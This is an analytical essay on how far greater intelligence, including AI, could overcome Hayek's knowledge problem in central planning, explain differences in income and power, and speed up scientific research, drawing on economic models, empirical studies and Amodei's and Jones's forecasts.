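In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that nobody has all the information relevant to planning an economy. He accepted that for somebody who did, "the problem which remains is purely one of logic." But much of the information concerns particular times and places, such as which truck is about to make a trip half empty. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people who use it buy less without having to know why.

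Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967. His answer to Hayek was now "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was just a computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer.

A faster computer answers only part of Hayek's argument. A planner has at least three different obstacles to overcome:

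| Obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Solving the equations | Faster computers or better methods |
| Collecting facts that people know but have not recorded | Sensors and better records |
| Getting honest reports from people who gain by lying | Inspection, or rewards that make honesty pay |

### Twelve million products

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the plan that gets the most out of limited supplies. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, estimated in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) how long this would take for a whole economy. If the plan has $n$ quantities to choose and $m$ constraints, and may miss the best result by $\epsilon$, the best guaranteed methods need a number of steps proportional to

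$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^2\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, $n$, the work grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$. A plan with ten times as many quantities then takes about 3,200 times as much work.

In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi supposes, generously for 2012, that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to count them separately. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities, and one plan takes about 32 billion times as long, or 1,000 years. Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the allowed error. Calculating only the best prices and letting factories choose their own quantities is no easier by any known method.

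Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years isn't conclusive, because the time needed to solve computing problems of this kind has fallen quickly before. The optimization expert Martin Grötschel calculated that a production plan that would have taken 82 years to compute in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Another improvement of that size would cut the thousand years to about 12 minutes. Shalizi's formula also covers the hardest linear problems, and real planning may be easier because most products use only a few others as inputs. But Shalizi points out that the problem still doesn't split into independent pieces, because an hour of labor spent on coats can't also go into ball bearings.

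Fixed costs are harder to deal with. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a lot even if it carries almost nothing, so the planner has to choose between running the whole flight and not running it. Fifty such yes-or-no decisions have about a thousand trillion combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every problem of this kind. But markets don't handle fixed costs perfectly either, and a planner would only have to do better than the market. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that technology companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. Greater intelligence would help more with this obstacle than with the others, by finding better methods as well as by using faster machines.

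But the planner also needs to know what to aim for. It has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more diaper, and make similar choices for millions of other goods. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, say three diapers to a towel, and then producing as much as possible, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but Shalizi objects that officials would then fill in the details, which depend on people's values as much as the summary does. A company has a simpler goal, because it can compare towels and diapers by the profit they bring.

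### Mirrors that nobody can describe

Even recorded facts take work to use. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) repeats a researcher's complaint, from a 1973 book on Soviet planning, that he spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data and only 10 percent on modeling. Other knowledge isn't recorded anywhere. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and said that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they stay upright.

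The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that nobody knows how Zeiss does this, including the people who work there. The skill consists of many small tricks, and each employee knows different ones and may not notice using them. Smith's evidence is that nobody has stolen the technology. He thinks that if a blueprint were enough, Chinese hackers would have taken it, and if a few former employees could explain the process, somebody in China would have paid them millions for it. This evidence is indirect, since a rival might also lack Zeiss's equipment or suppliers.

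Smith thinks AI could capture such knowledge from sensors and recordings of people at work. But recording wouldn't be enough for his rare earth refinery, because the workers in his example would be American and wouldn't know the tricks Chinese refiners have built up over four decades. The AI would have to rediscover those tricks by suggesting changes, having the plant try them, and keeping the few that worked. That would take time and a refinery. Sensors inside Zeiss could capture the existing skill more directly, but only if Zeiss allowed them.

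Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* objects that somebody has to decide what to record. In its example, a bank manager meets a business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she couldn't list all these cues. A transcript and the company's accounts would leave many of them out.

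The same essay admits that driving once seemed to be this kind of skill too. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. Cameras and other sensors captured enough of the cues drivers use that nobody had to list them all. Cosmos Institute replies that a banker has to interpret people's intentions, which is a different kind of task from steering. That may be true, but a bank could test this by checking whether a model trained on recorded meetings predicts unpaid loans as well as its managers do. The manager would see things that the recording missed, while the model could compare the meeting with a million others. In Blackwell's terms, neither one's information is a garbling of the other's, so which is better depends on the decision.

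### Asking people who gain by lying

A planner can allow for random errors in the data and still do well on average. Lies are a bigger problem, and Shalizi thinks there is no good mathematical way to deal with them.

Suppose a steelworks needs 60 truckloads of coal a year if it has a new furnace and 100 if it has an old one. Only its manager knows which it has, and the two are equally likely. The steel is worth 120 truckloads of coal to the planner. The manager can keep any coal the steelworks doesn't burn, and the planner counts that coal as lost.

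| Planner's policy | Average gain per steelworks |
|---|---|
| Deliver whatever the manager asks for | 20 |
| Never deliver more than 60 | 30 |
| Deliver what each furnace really needs | 40 |

If the planner delivers whatever managers ask for, they all ask for 100 truckloads, and the average gain is 20. If it never delivers more than 60, the works with old furnaces close, but it gains 60 from each of the others. A reward for admitting to a new furnace must be worth at least the 40 truckloads a manager gives up by being honest, which brings the average gain back to 20. No system of rewards does better than 30. An intelligent planner can therefore find the best rule for dealing with managers who lie, but it can gain the last 10 only if someone inspects the furnaces.

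A planner that learns from past results can discourage managers from producing as much as they could. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who showed what a factory could do got a harder target. The better a planner is at inferring a factory's capacity from its output, the more reason managers have to hold output down.

Recording skilled workers creates a similar conflict. According to the working paper *Labor as Capital*, firms used to have to rent expertise by employing the people who had it, but they can now use recordings to turn it into AI systems that they own. Workers who expect this may demand more pay to be recorded, or hold back their best tricks during recording, although sensors are harder to fool than questionnaires.

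Private ownership removes some of the need for honest reports. A steelworks owner who pays for the coal will buy the 60 truckloads the works needs, without having to tell anyone about its new furnace. A contractor in a market can still exaggerate its costs, but a rival can then offer to do the work for less.

### When headquarters can own the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters process far more data.

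One model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. All three can put effort into improving the business, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Afterwards they divide the proceeds, and each one's share is the amount they add by joining, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined. A manager who owns a café can earn something from it even without headquarters, so owning it gives the manager more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes.

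Take as one unit what a manager's extra effort adds when the manager and headquarters run that café together. Let $\alpha$ be what the same effort would add if the manager ran it alone, and $\lambda$ what it adds if headquarters directs both cafés. The manager's incentive includes a term of $\lambda/6$ if headquarters owns the cafés, and $1/6+\alpha/2$ if the managers own them. The other terms are the same. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if

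$$\lambda>1+3\alpha.$$

If a manager could get 20 percent of the value alone, central ownership would win when coordination made the manager's effort more than 60 percent more valuable. It can also win with a smaller gain, because it gives headquarters more reason to put in effort too.

The result changes if a manager's knowledge can't be transferred, because headquarters then can't use a café without its manager. If headquarters reaches a deal with only one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café. Local ownership is therefore always better, as Hayek thought. If AI can put the manager's knowledge into a database, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and the condition above applies again.

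With $N$ cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only $K$, the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

For central control to be worthwhile with 100 cafés and $\alpha=0.2$, coordination has to multiply the value of a manager's effort by about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but by only 1.2 if it can handle all of them. More processing power can therefore make central control worthwhile even if the gains from coordination stay the same. But the model leaves out lying, because it assumes that headquarters receives the knowledge intact once AI can write it down.

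Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Mergers and cheaper finance could explain part of this rise.

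The evidence also concerns companies, which are much easier to plan than economies. Walmart's planners can look up what trucks, land and rival products cost because other people trade them. The economist Murray Rothbard argued in 1962 that a single company owning everything would lose these outside prices and face the problem that Mises described. Large retailers show that central planning can work inside a market, but their success is weak evidence that planning could replace the market.

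AI might not favor large companies. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a café chain's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in the franchise manual. If AI gave café owners the headquarters' skills, they might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this could happen, but expect central control to win where coordination matters a great deal. They also expect some decisions to stay local because rare situations leave little data to learn from, messages take time to travel, or the law requires it.

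### Products nobody had asked for

Economists in Hayek's tradition mostly reject the idea that AI could collect the knowledge a planner needs. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* distinguishes data from knowledge, and computation from the economic calculation that people do when they trade. The AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not for lack of intelligence. Commenting on that statement on the blog Cafe Hayek (2026), the economist Donald Boudreaux writes that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

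The skeptics' best argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. A planner with a perfect record of what consumers said they wanted would have rejected the Walkman, because people came to want it only after they had seen it.

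The example supports Hayek's side less than it seems to. Morita overruled the rest of the company from the top, and a planner could also build a new product and see whether it sold. A market's advantage is that many people can make different bets without needing one person's permission. If ten firms back ten independent ideas, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If a planner backs ten projects that all depend on the same hunch, that chance is still 10 percent.

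A planner could get the same 65 percent by funding ten teams that disagree, letting customers choose among their products and closing the teams that fail, but this would recreate much of a market. Shalizi reaches a similar result by considering the computation that planning requires. If planners split the economy into pieces small enough to calculate separately, each piece starts to look like a firm.

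*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why an economy might benefit from both planning and bankruptcy. Planning inside a company is fast but can be badly wrong, and bankruptcy is a slow but reliable test of whether the plans work. A bankruptcy provides only one bit of feedback on what may have been billions of decisions, so improving an economy through bankruptcies alone would be very slow. A more intelligent planner could run larger companies well and need this test less often, but it would still need some way to find out that it was wrong.

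Computer experiments have not yet settled how much a planner could discover for itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central planning with planning by several independent centers, but it fixes the products and the ways of making them in advance, so no planner in it could invent a new product such as the Walkman.

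## What do people lack when they fail: ability, knowledge, money or authority?

The debate about central planning relies on models and a few large companies. Records about individuals are much better, because armies have tested the reasoning of millions of young men and tax offices have recorded what those men later earned. These records show how income varies with ability, but experiments that gave people money or advice and changed nothing else are better evidence of what those people lacked.

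### Test scores, income and wealth

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reports an average correlation of 0.20 between intelligence test scores and income, from 31 studies of 58,758 people. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Parents' income predicts a person's income equally well (0.20), education better (0.29), and conscientiousness much worse (0.07).

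Some studies find stronger links. *Who Does Well in Life?* (Duckworth, Weir and colleagues, 2012) used Social Security records for 9,646 mostly older Americans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income?*, by the sociologist Nicholas Wolfinger, covers about 7,100 American parents over 26 survey rounds. The last column of the table assumes that scores and success are both normally distributed.

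| Source | Measure of success | Correlation with test scores | Chance that the higher scorer of two people has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strenze | Income | 0.20 | 56 percent |
| Duckworth and colleagues | Lifetime earnings | 0.34 | 61 percent |
| Duckworth and colleagues | Household wealth, on a logarithmic scale | 0.40 | 63 percent |
| Institute for Family Studies | Family income over many years | 0.46 | 65 percent |

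Some of the difference probably comes from luck in a single year's income, which averages out over a career. If half of the variation in one year's income is temporary, a correlation of 0.20 with that year's income implies a correlation of 0.28 with lasting income. The older Americans also took their tests late in life, so their careers may have affected their scores.

Researchers disagree more about wealth. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. But according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), he found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth, and suspected that people with high scores save less. Marks (2022), in *Cognitive Ability Has Powerful, Widespread and Robust Effects on Social Stratification*, used the same survey and found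 that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 43 percent more wealth at around age 35 than others with similar family backgrounds, education and occupations. In a younger group the figure was 25 percent. Marks's figures leave out people with no wealth or with net debts, which may partly explain the disagreement.

None of these correlations proves that ability causes success. Strenze describes three possible explanations for them. Able people may solve everyday problems better. Having rich parents may raise both a person's test scores and their income, or schools and employers may give the best places to people who do well on tests, whatever the tests measure. Scores still predict income among people whose parents had similar education and incomes, so family background can't fully explain the correlation. But family background also predicts income among people with similar scores.

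Inheritance offers a cleaner test, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. *Random Genetic Variation Links Personality to Earnings and Wealth* (Carvalho, van Alten and colleagues, 2026) used this randomness to study about 39,000 Dutch people. People whose genes inclined them one standard deviation further toward emotional stability earned 3.3 percent more. A genetic inclination toward conscientiousness raised wealth but had much less effect on earnings.

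The earnings effect is larger than it looks, because that standard deviation of genetic inclination raised measured emotional stability by only 0.14 standard deviations. But the same genes can affect several traits, and the effect on earnings fell by about a third when the researchers accounted for genes linked to education. The study concerns personality rather than ability, but it shows that test scores leave out some of what makes people succeed, such as staying calm and following through on plans, which also affect how well people act on what they know.

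### Chief executives and top earners

If success depended mainly on intelligence, the most successful people should be exceptionally intelligent. This can be checked in Sweden, where the army tested nearly all young men at about 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) combined scores for cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent of men. About 65,000 of the 1.3 million men in the sample scored at least that well, far more than there are large companies to run.

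The executives' pay was much more unusual than their traits. In their 2014 working paper, Adams and colleagues put them in the top 0.2 percent for pay and found that the three traits explained less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and everyone else's. In the published paper, they conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient to reach the top. "Necessary" is too strong, since half of these executives scored outside the top 5 percent, but very low scores must be a serious handicap.

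*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) is a study of 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post about the study, describes models in which early success makes later success more likely, so that lucky people of moderate ability outnumber the few who are extremely able. A simpler model can also produce it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people are very able, and half of them get good jobs, as do 5 percent of the other 9,000. Very able people then hold 53 percent of the good jobs. If a lottery promotes one in five of these jobholders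 to a top job, very able people will also hold 53 percent of the top jobs. If 1 percent of everyone without a good job then inherits a top job, very able people's share of the top jobs falls to 37 percent.

The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) looked for it in very similar data from Finland and found the opposite, with average ability rising faster near the top of the earnings range. The two countries' figures are almost the same for the bottom 90 percent of earners. Terviö could not explain why they differ above that, but suggested that business owners may be reporting some of their earnings as investment income, or that future top earners took the test less seriously in Sweden.

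The findings from the two countries differ less on how able top earners are. In Finland, men in the top 1 percent of earnings had test scores at the 80th percentile on average. In both countries, most people with excellent scores are not top earners, and most top earners don't have extraordinary scores.

### Giving people money

In 2008 the economists Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff reported an experiment with very small businesses in Sri Lanka, such as repair shops and lace makers. They gave randomly chosen owners about $100 or $200, either as cash or as equipment and stock. The smaller grant was worth about three months of a typical owner's profit. On average it raised monthly profits by about 5 percent of its value, a return of roughly 60 percent a year, which was far above market interest rates. These owners already knew how to use more capital profitably but lacked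 the money.

The return was higher for owners who had more schooling or could remember longer strings of digits, so money and ability seem to have been complements. The grants raised profits only for men. About five years after the grants, the men who had received one were 10 percentage points more likely to still be in business and earned $8 to $12 more a month. The women still showed no gain. In 2019 Arielle Bernhardt and colleagues found that women often put the money into their husbands' businesses, which is a likely reason for the difference. Where the woman ran the household's only business, household income did rise.

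Money doesn't always have lasting effects. In Uganda, Christopher Blattman and colleagues studied grants of about $400 per person that the government gave to groups of young people to start skilled trades. After four years, the recipients earned 38 percent more than similar people without grants. After nine years, the others had caught up in earnings, although the recipients still owned more and were more likely to practice a skilled trade. For the people who caught up, a lack of money had delayed higher earnings rather than prevented them.

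A shortage of money can also be permanent. In 2022 Clare Balboni and colleagues published an 11-year study of 6,000 very poor households in rural Bangladesh, some of which had received a cow from the charity BRAC. If people stay poor because they lack ability or motivation, each household should drift back to its old level of wealth, whereas if there is a poverty trap, its later wealth depends on how much it owns after the gift.

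Let $k_t$ be a household's wealth this year and $\phi$ the rule that turns it into next year's wealth:

$$k_{t+1}=\phi(k_t).$$

A trap has a threshold $k^*$ at which wealth stays the same, and around it the slope of $\phi$ is greater than 1. If the slope is 1.2, a household that starts 100 above the threshold will be 120 above it after one year and 144 above it after two. A household that starts 100 below falls further below it at the same rate. Balboni and colleagues found such a threshold at about $500, adjusted for local prices. Households that the cow lifted above it kept getting richer and moved from casual labor into raising livestock, while those still below it slid back. A smaller gift to more people could therefore have achieved much less.

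Households were chosen at random to receive a cow, but what they owned beforehand wasn't random, so those above and below the threshold may have differed in other ways. BRAC also trained the recipients and visited them regularly. In Ghana, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar program against a gift of animals alone, which had no comparable lasting effect. Some people who seem to lack only money may also need advice or encouragement to use it.

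### Giving people knowledge

In a study published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave 14 textile plants near Mumbai five months of free consulting and compared them with six plants that received only a month of diagnosis. The consultants introduced 38 ordinary practices, such as recording why machines broke down and tracking the yarn in storage. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The plants were large businesses, so many of their owners could have paid for such improvements. According to Bloom and colleagues, the main obstacle was that owners either hadn't heard of the practices or didn't believe they would help.

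The consulting would normally have cost about $250,000 per plant, and it raised annual profit by roughly $300,000. That is a return of about 120 percent a year, twice that of the Sri Lankan grants. But the comparison is rough, because the businesses were very different and the Indian study covered only 20 plants. The consultants also spent months in the plants getting people to change their habits, so they provided more than information.

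Nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. They still used many more practices than the comparison plants. The practices had spread to other plants of the same firms, but hardly at all to the other firms in the study.

In an experiment with 160 small tailoring businesses in Ghana, Dean Karlan, Ryan Knight and Christopher Udry gave some tailors consulting, some cash, and some both. The tailors followed the advice for a while and invested more, but none of the three treatments raised average profits. The tailors may have needed more customers, or the advice may have been wrong for such small businesses.

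Knowing prices helped people greatly in one famous case. Fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala used to choose a beach market without knowing the prices elsewhere. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats found no buyers at the village of Badagara and threw away their fish, while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometers were about to leave with nothing. Phone companies then extended mobile coverage along the coast in stages, so the economist Robert Jensen could compare regions before and after they got it.

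Jensen (2007) reported that fishermen with phones called several markets before landing. Price differences between the markets nearly vanished, and so did waste, which had been 5 to 8 percent of the catch. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 percent and consumers paid 4 percent less. The fishermen used information to get fish to people who wanted it, whereas the traders in Hirshleifer's corn market could gain from early news only at one another's expense.

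Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell later interviewed fishermen in Kerala and found that this way of selling was common only on some kinds of boats. Other fishermen sold through agents who had lent them money, so they weren't free to go to the beach with the highest price. These findings limit how widely Jensen's explanation applies, though they don't refute his price data.

Attempts to repeat the success with farmers have mostly disappointed. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten found that a service texting crop prices to farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra had no significant effect on what they earned. In West Bengal, Sandip Mitra and colleagues told potato farmers the prices in nearby wholesale markets, which also made little difference to their average revenue. The farmers had no direct access to those markets and had to sell to local middlemen, so knowing the wholesale price gave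 them little bargaining power.

All these experiments took place where researchers already suspected a shortage. They show that some people fail for lack of money and others for lack of knowledge, but they can't show how common each problem is.

### Authority and trust

The Kerala agents and Bengal middlemen had power because of their position, which may have had little to do with how well they reasoned. Patel makes a similar argument about political leaders. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have given people the wrong idea of power by rewarding strategic reasoning. Real power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Physicists are probably better at abstract reasoning than a US president, but the president has more power because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate.

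But the best reasoner would rarely be in charge even if intelligence helped people gain power. Suppose intelligence and political success are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and the most successful of 100 million people becomes the leader. That person would be about 5.7 standard deviations above average in political success, but only about 1.7 above average in intelligence. More than four million people would be at least as intelligent. The leader's other qualities, and luck, matter more at the extreme. Patel's examples therefore count against the idea that intelligence is the same as power, but they don't show that it contributes little.

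Close elections are a better test of the effect of authority, because a candidate who barely wins usually resembles one who barely loses. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared the estates that British parliamentary candidates left when they died. Winning a seat nearly doubled the wealth of Conservative candidates, largely because it helped them become company directors. It had no clear effect on the wealth of Labour candidates, probably because trade unions discouraged such jobs. So authority can bring money to people of similar ability, but how much depends on the institution that grants it.

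Patel cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, as an example of brilliance without power. James Watt did much better from steam, but he had a rich partner, Matthew Boulton, and an Act of Parliament that extended his patent until 1800. Two cases are limited evidence, but the contrast shows how money and legal rights can help an inventor get rich from an invention.

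### Do smarter nations do better?

Patel adds that although Trevithick gained little from his intelligence, Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average test score matters much more to its people than their own scores do. Jones and Joel Schneider estimated that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with about 6 percent higher income per person. Jones thinks this is because high-scoring populations save more and cooperate better, so each person benefits from intelligent neighbors.

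A strong correlation between national test scores and national income wouldn't be enough to show that people's ability affects other people's incomes, because averaging removes individual luck even when nobody affects anybody else. Suppose ability and income have a correlation of 0.2 among individuals and everything else is independent luck. Across towns of 10,000 people whose average abilities differ by 0.3 standard deviations, the correlation between average ability and average income would be about 0.99. Jones's better evidence is that an extra point goes with about 1 percent more income among individuals but 6 percent more among countries, since averaging alone wouldn't make the effect of a point larger.

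But the 6 percent may be partly a result of wealth, because rich countries feed and educate their children better, which raises test scores. The data are also poor. Jones relied on figures compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who often had only a small, unrepresentative sample for a country and sometimes filled gaps with figures from its neighbors. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average score of about 82, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's figure of below 70. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Western countries.

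Defenders point out that the national figures agree fairly well with international school tests. This supports the claim that countries differ in measured skills, but not that those skills caused the wealth, because school tests also depend on schooling. Spillovers between capable people are plausible, but we can't tell from these data how large they are.

### A thousand copies of a genius

Patel applies his argument to AI and expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. One reader of his essay replied that the limits of a lone genius wouldn't apply to AI. People have different talents and goals, so whoever can get them to work together gains power. Thousands of nearly identical copies of a capable model could already share a goal. Each could also combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel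 for people, which humans seldom do.

The reply makes a good case that copies would cooperate more easily with one another. An organization of a thousand Trevithicks who all wanted the same thing would lose less effort to rivalry than a normal company. But they would still need other people to sell them materials, obey their instructions or grant them permits, and agreeing among themselves wouldn't secure any of this. They might also all make the same mistakes. The reply is a weaker objection to Patel's view than it seems, since he expects something close to a firm of coordinated copies. It leaves open whether such a firm could gain authority over people.

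### Clean water

In his 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a lack of intelligence does not hold back economic growth today. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know how to build a good water system, but they face other obstacles. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, water workers fear for their jobs, shop owners don't want anyone to dig up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs profit from reselling water. He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

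People have sometimes overcome these obstacles. In 1993 the water authority in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, lost 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft and supplied only about a quarter of the city. Its new director, Ek Sonn Chan, dismissed corrupt staff, installed meters, raised prices and made powerful customers pay. By his account, he returned with armed police after a general put a gun to his head during a visit to install a meter. Fifteen years later the authority lost about 6 percent of its water and served around 90 percent of the city.

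Foreign donors paid for the new pipes, and the prime minister supported the reforms. An adviser with the same plan but no money or official backing would probably have failed. But other directors with official backing have achieved much less, so the plan and how Ek Sonn Chan carried it out mattered too. Better reasoning might help a reformer find a deal that opponents would accept, such as guaranteed jobs for the water workers. Fukuyama is right that a design for a water system is not enough, but persuading people and planning reforms also take intelligence.

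### Why a weak correlation says so little

Fukuyama and Patel both rely on how little intelligence seems to explain about differences between people. But a correlation depends on how much people differ, as well as on how much ability helps. If $r$ is the correlation in one group, and ability varies $u$ times as much in another, the correlation there is

$$r_u=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}},$$

provided that each unit of ability has the same effect and luck matters as much as before. Starting from Strenze's 0.20, this gives:

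| Spread of ability compared with the general population | Correlation with income |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.10 |
| The same | 0.20 |
| Twice as large | 0.38 |
| Five times as large | 0.71 |
| Ten times as large | 0.90 |

Ability has the same effect in every row. So even if ability correlates only weakly with success among people, an agent could still have a decisive advantage if its ability exceeded theirs by far more than they differ from one another.

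Psychologists use this formula in studies of hiring. Companies tend to hire applicants with high scores, so scores vary less among employees than among all applicants, which makes the correlation between scores and job performance look too weak. Psychologists disagree about how much to correct for this. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier corrections had been too large, and lowered the usual estimate for ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran defend making such corrections in studies of existing employees. Extending these results to a mind far outside the human range is much less certain than extending them from employees to applicants, which psychologists still dispute how to do.

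The formula's assumptions are also weakest there. Each extra unit of ability might help less than the last, as it would for a prospector who can already read the survey perfectly but has only one drill. It might help more if an agent became able to do things that no person can.

Experiments are similarly limited, because researchers can measure the effect of large changes in money much more easily than large changes in ability. De Mel and colleagues could double a small business's capital with $200, but researchers have no comparable way to raise its owner's intelligence.

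## How much would far greater intelligence speed up research?

Research laboratories come close to testing how much more intelligence helps when they give work to AI models that keep improving. Research needs intelligence, information and resources, since scientists have to think, collect observations and pay for equipment. A large increase in one of these therefore shows how much the other two limit progress.

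### What a genius still has to wait for

In a 2024 essay, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit this "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever scientist | Experiments on cells instead of live animals |
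| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose among them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another can move chaotically | In biology, more precise measuring tools |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Simpler or cheaper trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

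Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, then less and less as it finds ways around all but the laws of physics. For biology, he guesses that AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei estimates that about one discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. He also thinks many of them could have come years earlier, and gives CRISPR as an example. Scientists first came across this bacterial defense against viruses about 25 years before they turned it into a tool for editing genes.

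CRISPR gene editing is weaker evidence than it seems that greater intelligence would speed up research, because much of the delay in inventing it came from missing information. In the 1980s biologists had only noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. They worked out in the 2000s that the sequences help bacteria fight viruses, and found a crucial part of the mechanism in 2011, a year before the editing tool was invented. More intelligent scientists might still have run the right experiments sooner.

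Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are compatible because experiments take time but can run side by side. A project that needs eight six-month rounds of experiments, with a total of two years of thinking between them, takes six years. Instant thinking would cut this to four years, and experiments so well designed that three rounds were enough would cut it further to 18 months. More intelligence would then help only by removing another round or shortening one. But a thousand such projects could finish in the same 18 months if there were enough laboratories.

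Critics object that Amodei underestimates how much greater intelligence could speed up research. Apart from physical laws, he doesn't show that any of his limits is fixed, and a far more intelligent agent might get around the others in ways nobody has thought of. An accurate simulation of a cell, for instance, could replace many experiments. This possibility is a good reason not to treat his forecast as an upper bound. But scientists would need a lot of data to build and check the simulation, so they would still have to wait for some experiments before they could rely on it. Both sides are guessing how many rounds of experiments an extremely intelligent scientist would need.

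### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, breaks the question into three numbers. They are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter $\theta$. The rate of progress $\dot Z$ is proportional to a generalized mean of the output $r(j)$ of every task:

$$\dot Z\;\propto\;\left(\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right)^{1/\theta}.$$

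Jones assumes that $\theta$ is negative, so one badly done task holds back the whole project however well the others go. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine only where the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person, and it divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

The solution is simple when $\theta=-1$, which gives the harmonic mean. If $c(j)$ is the cost of one unit of output at task $j$, a budget $D$ buys

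$$\dot Z\;\propto\;\frac{D}{\left(\int_0^1\sqrt{c(j)}\,dj\right)^2},$$

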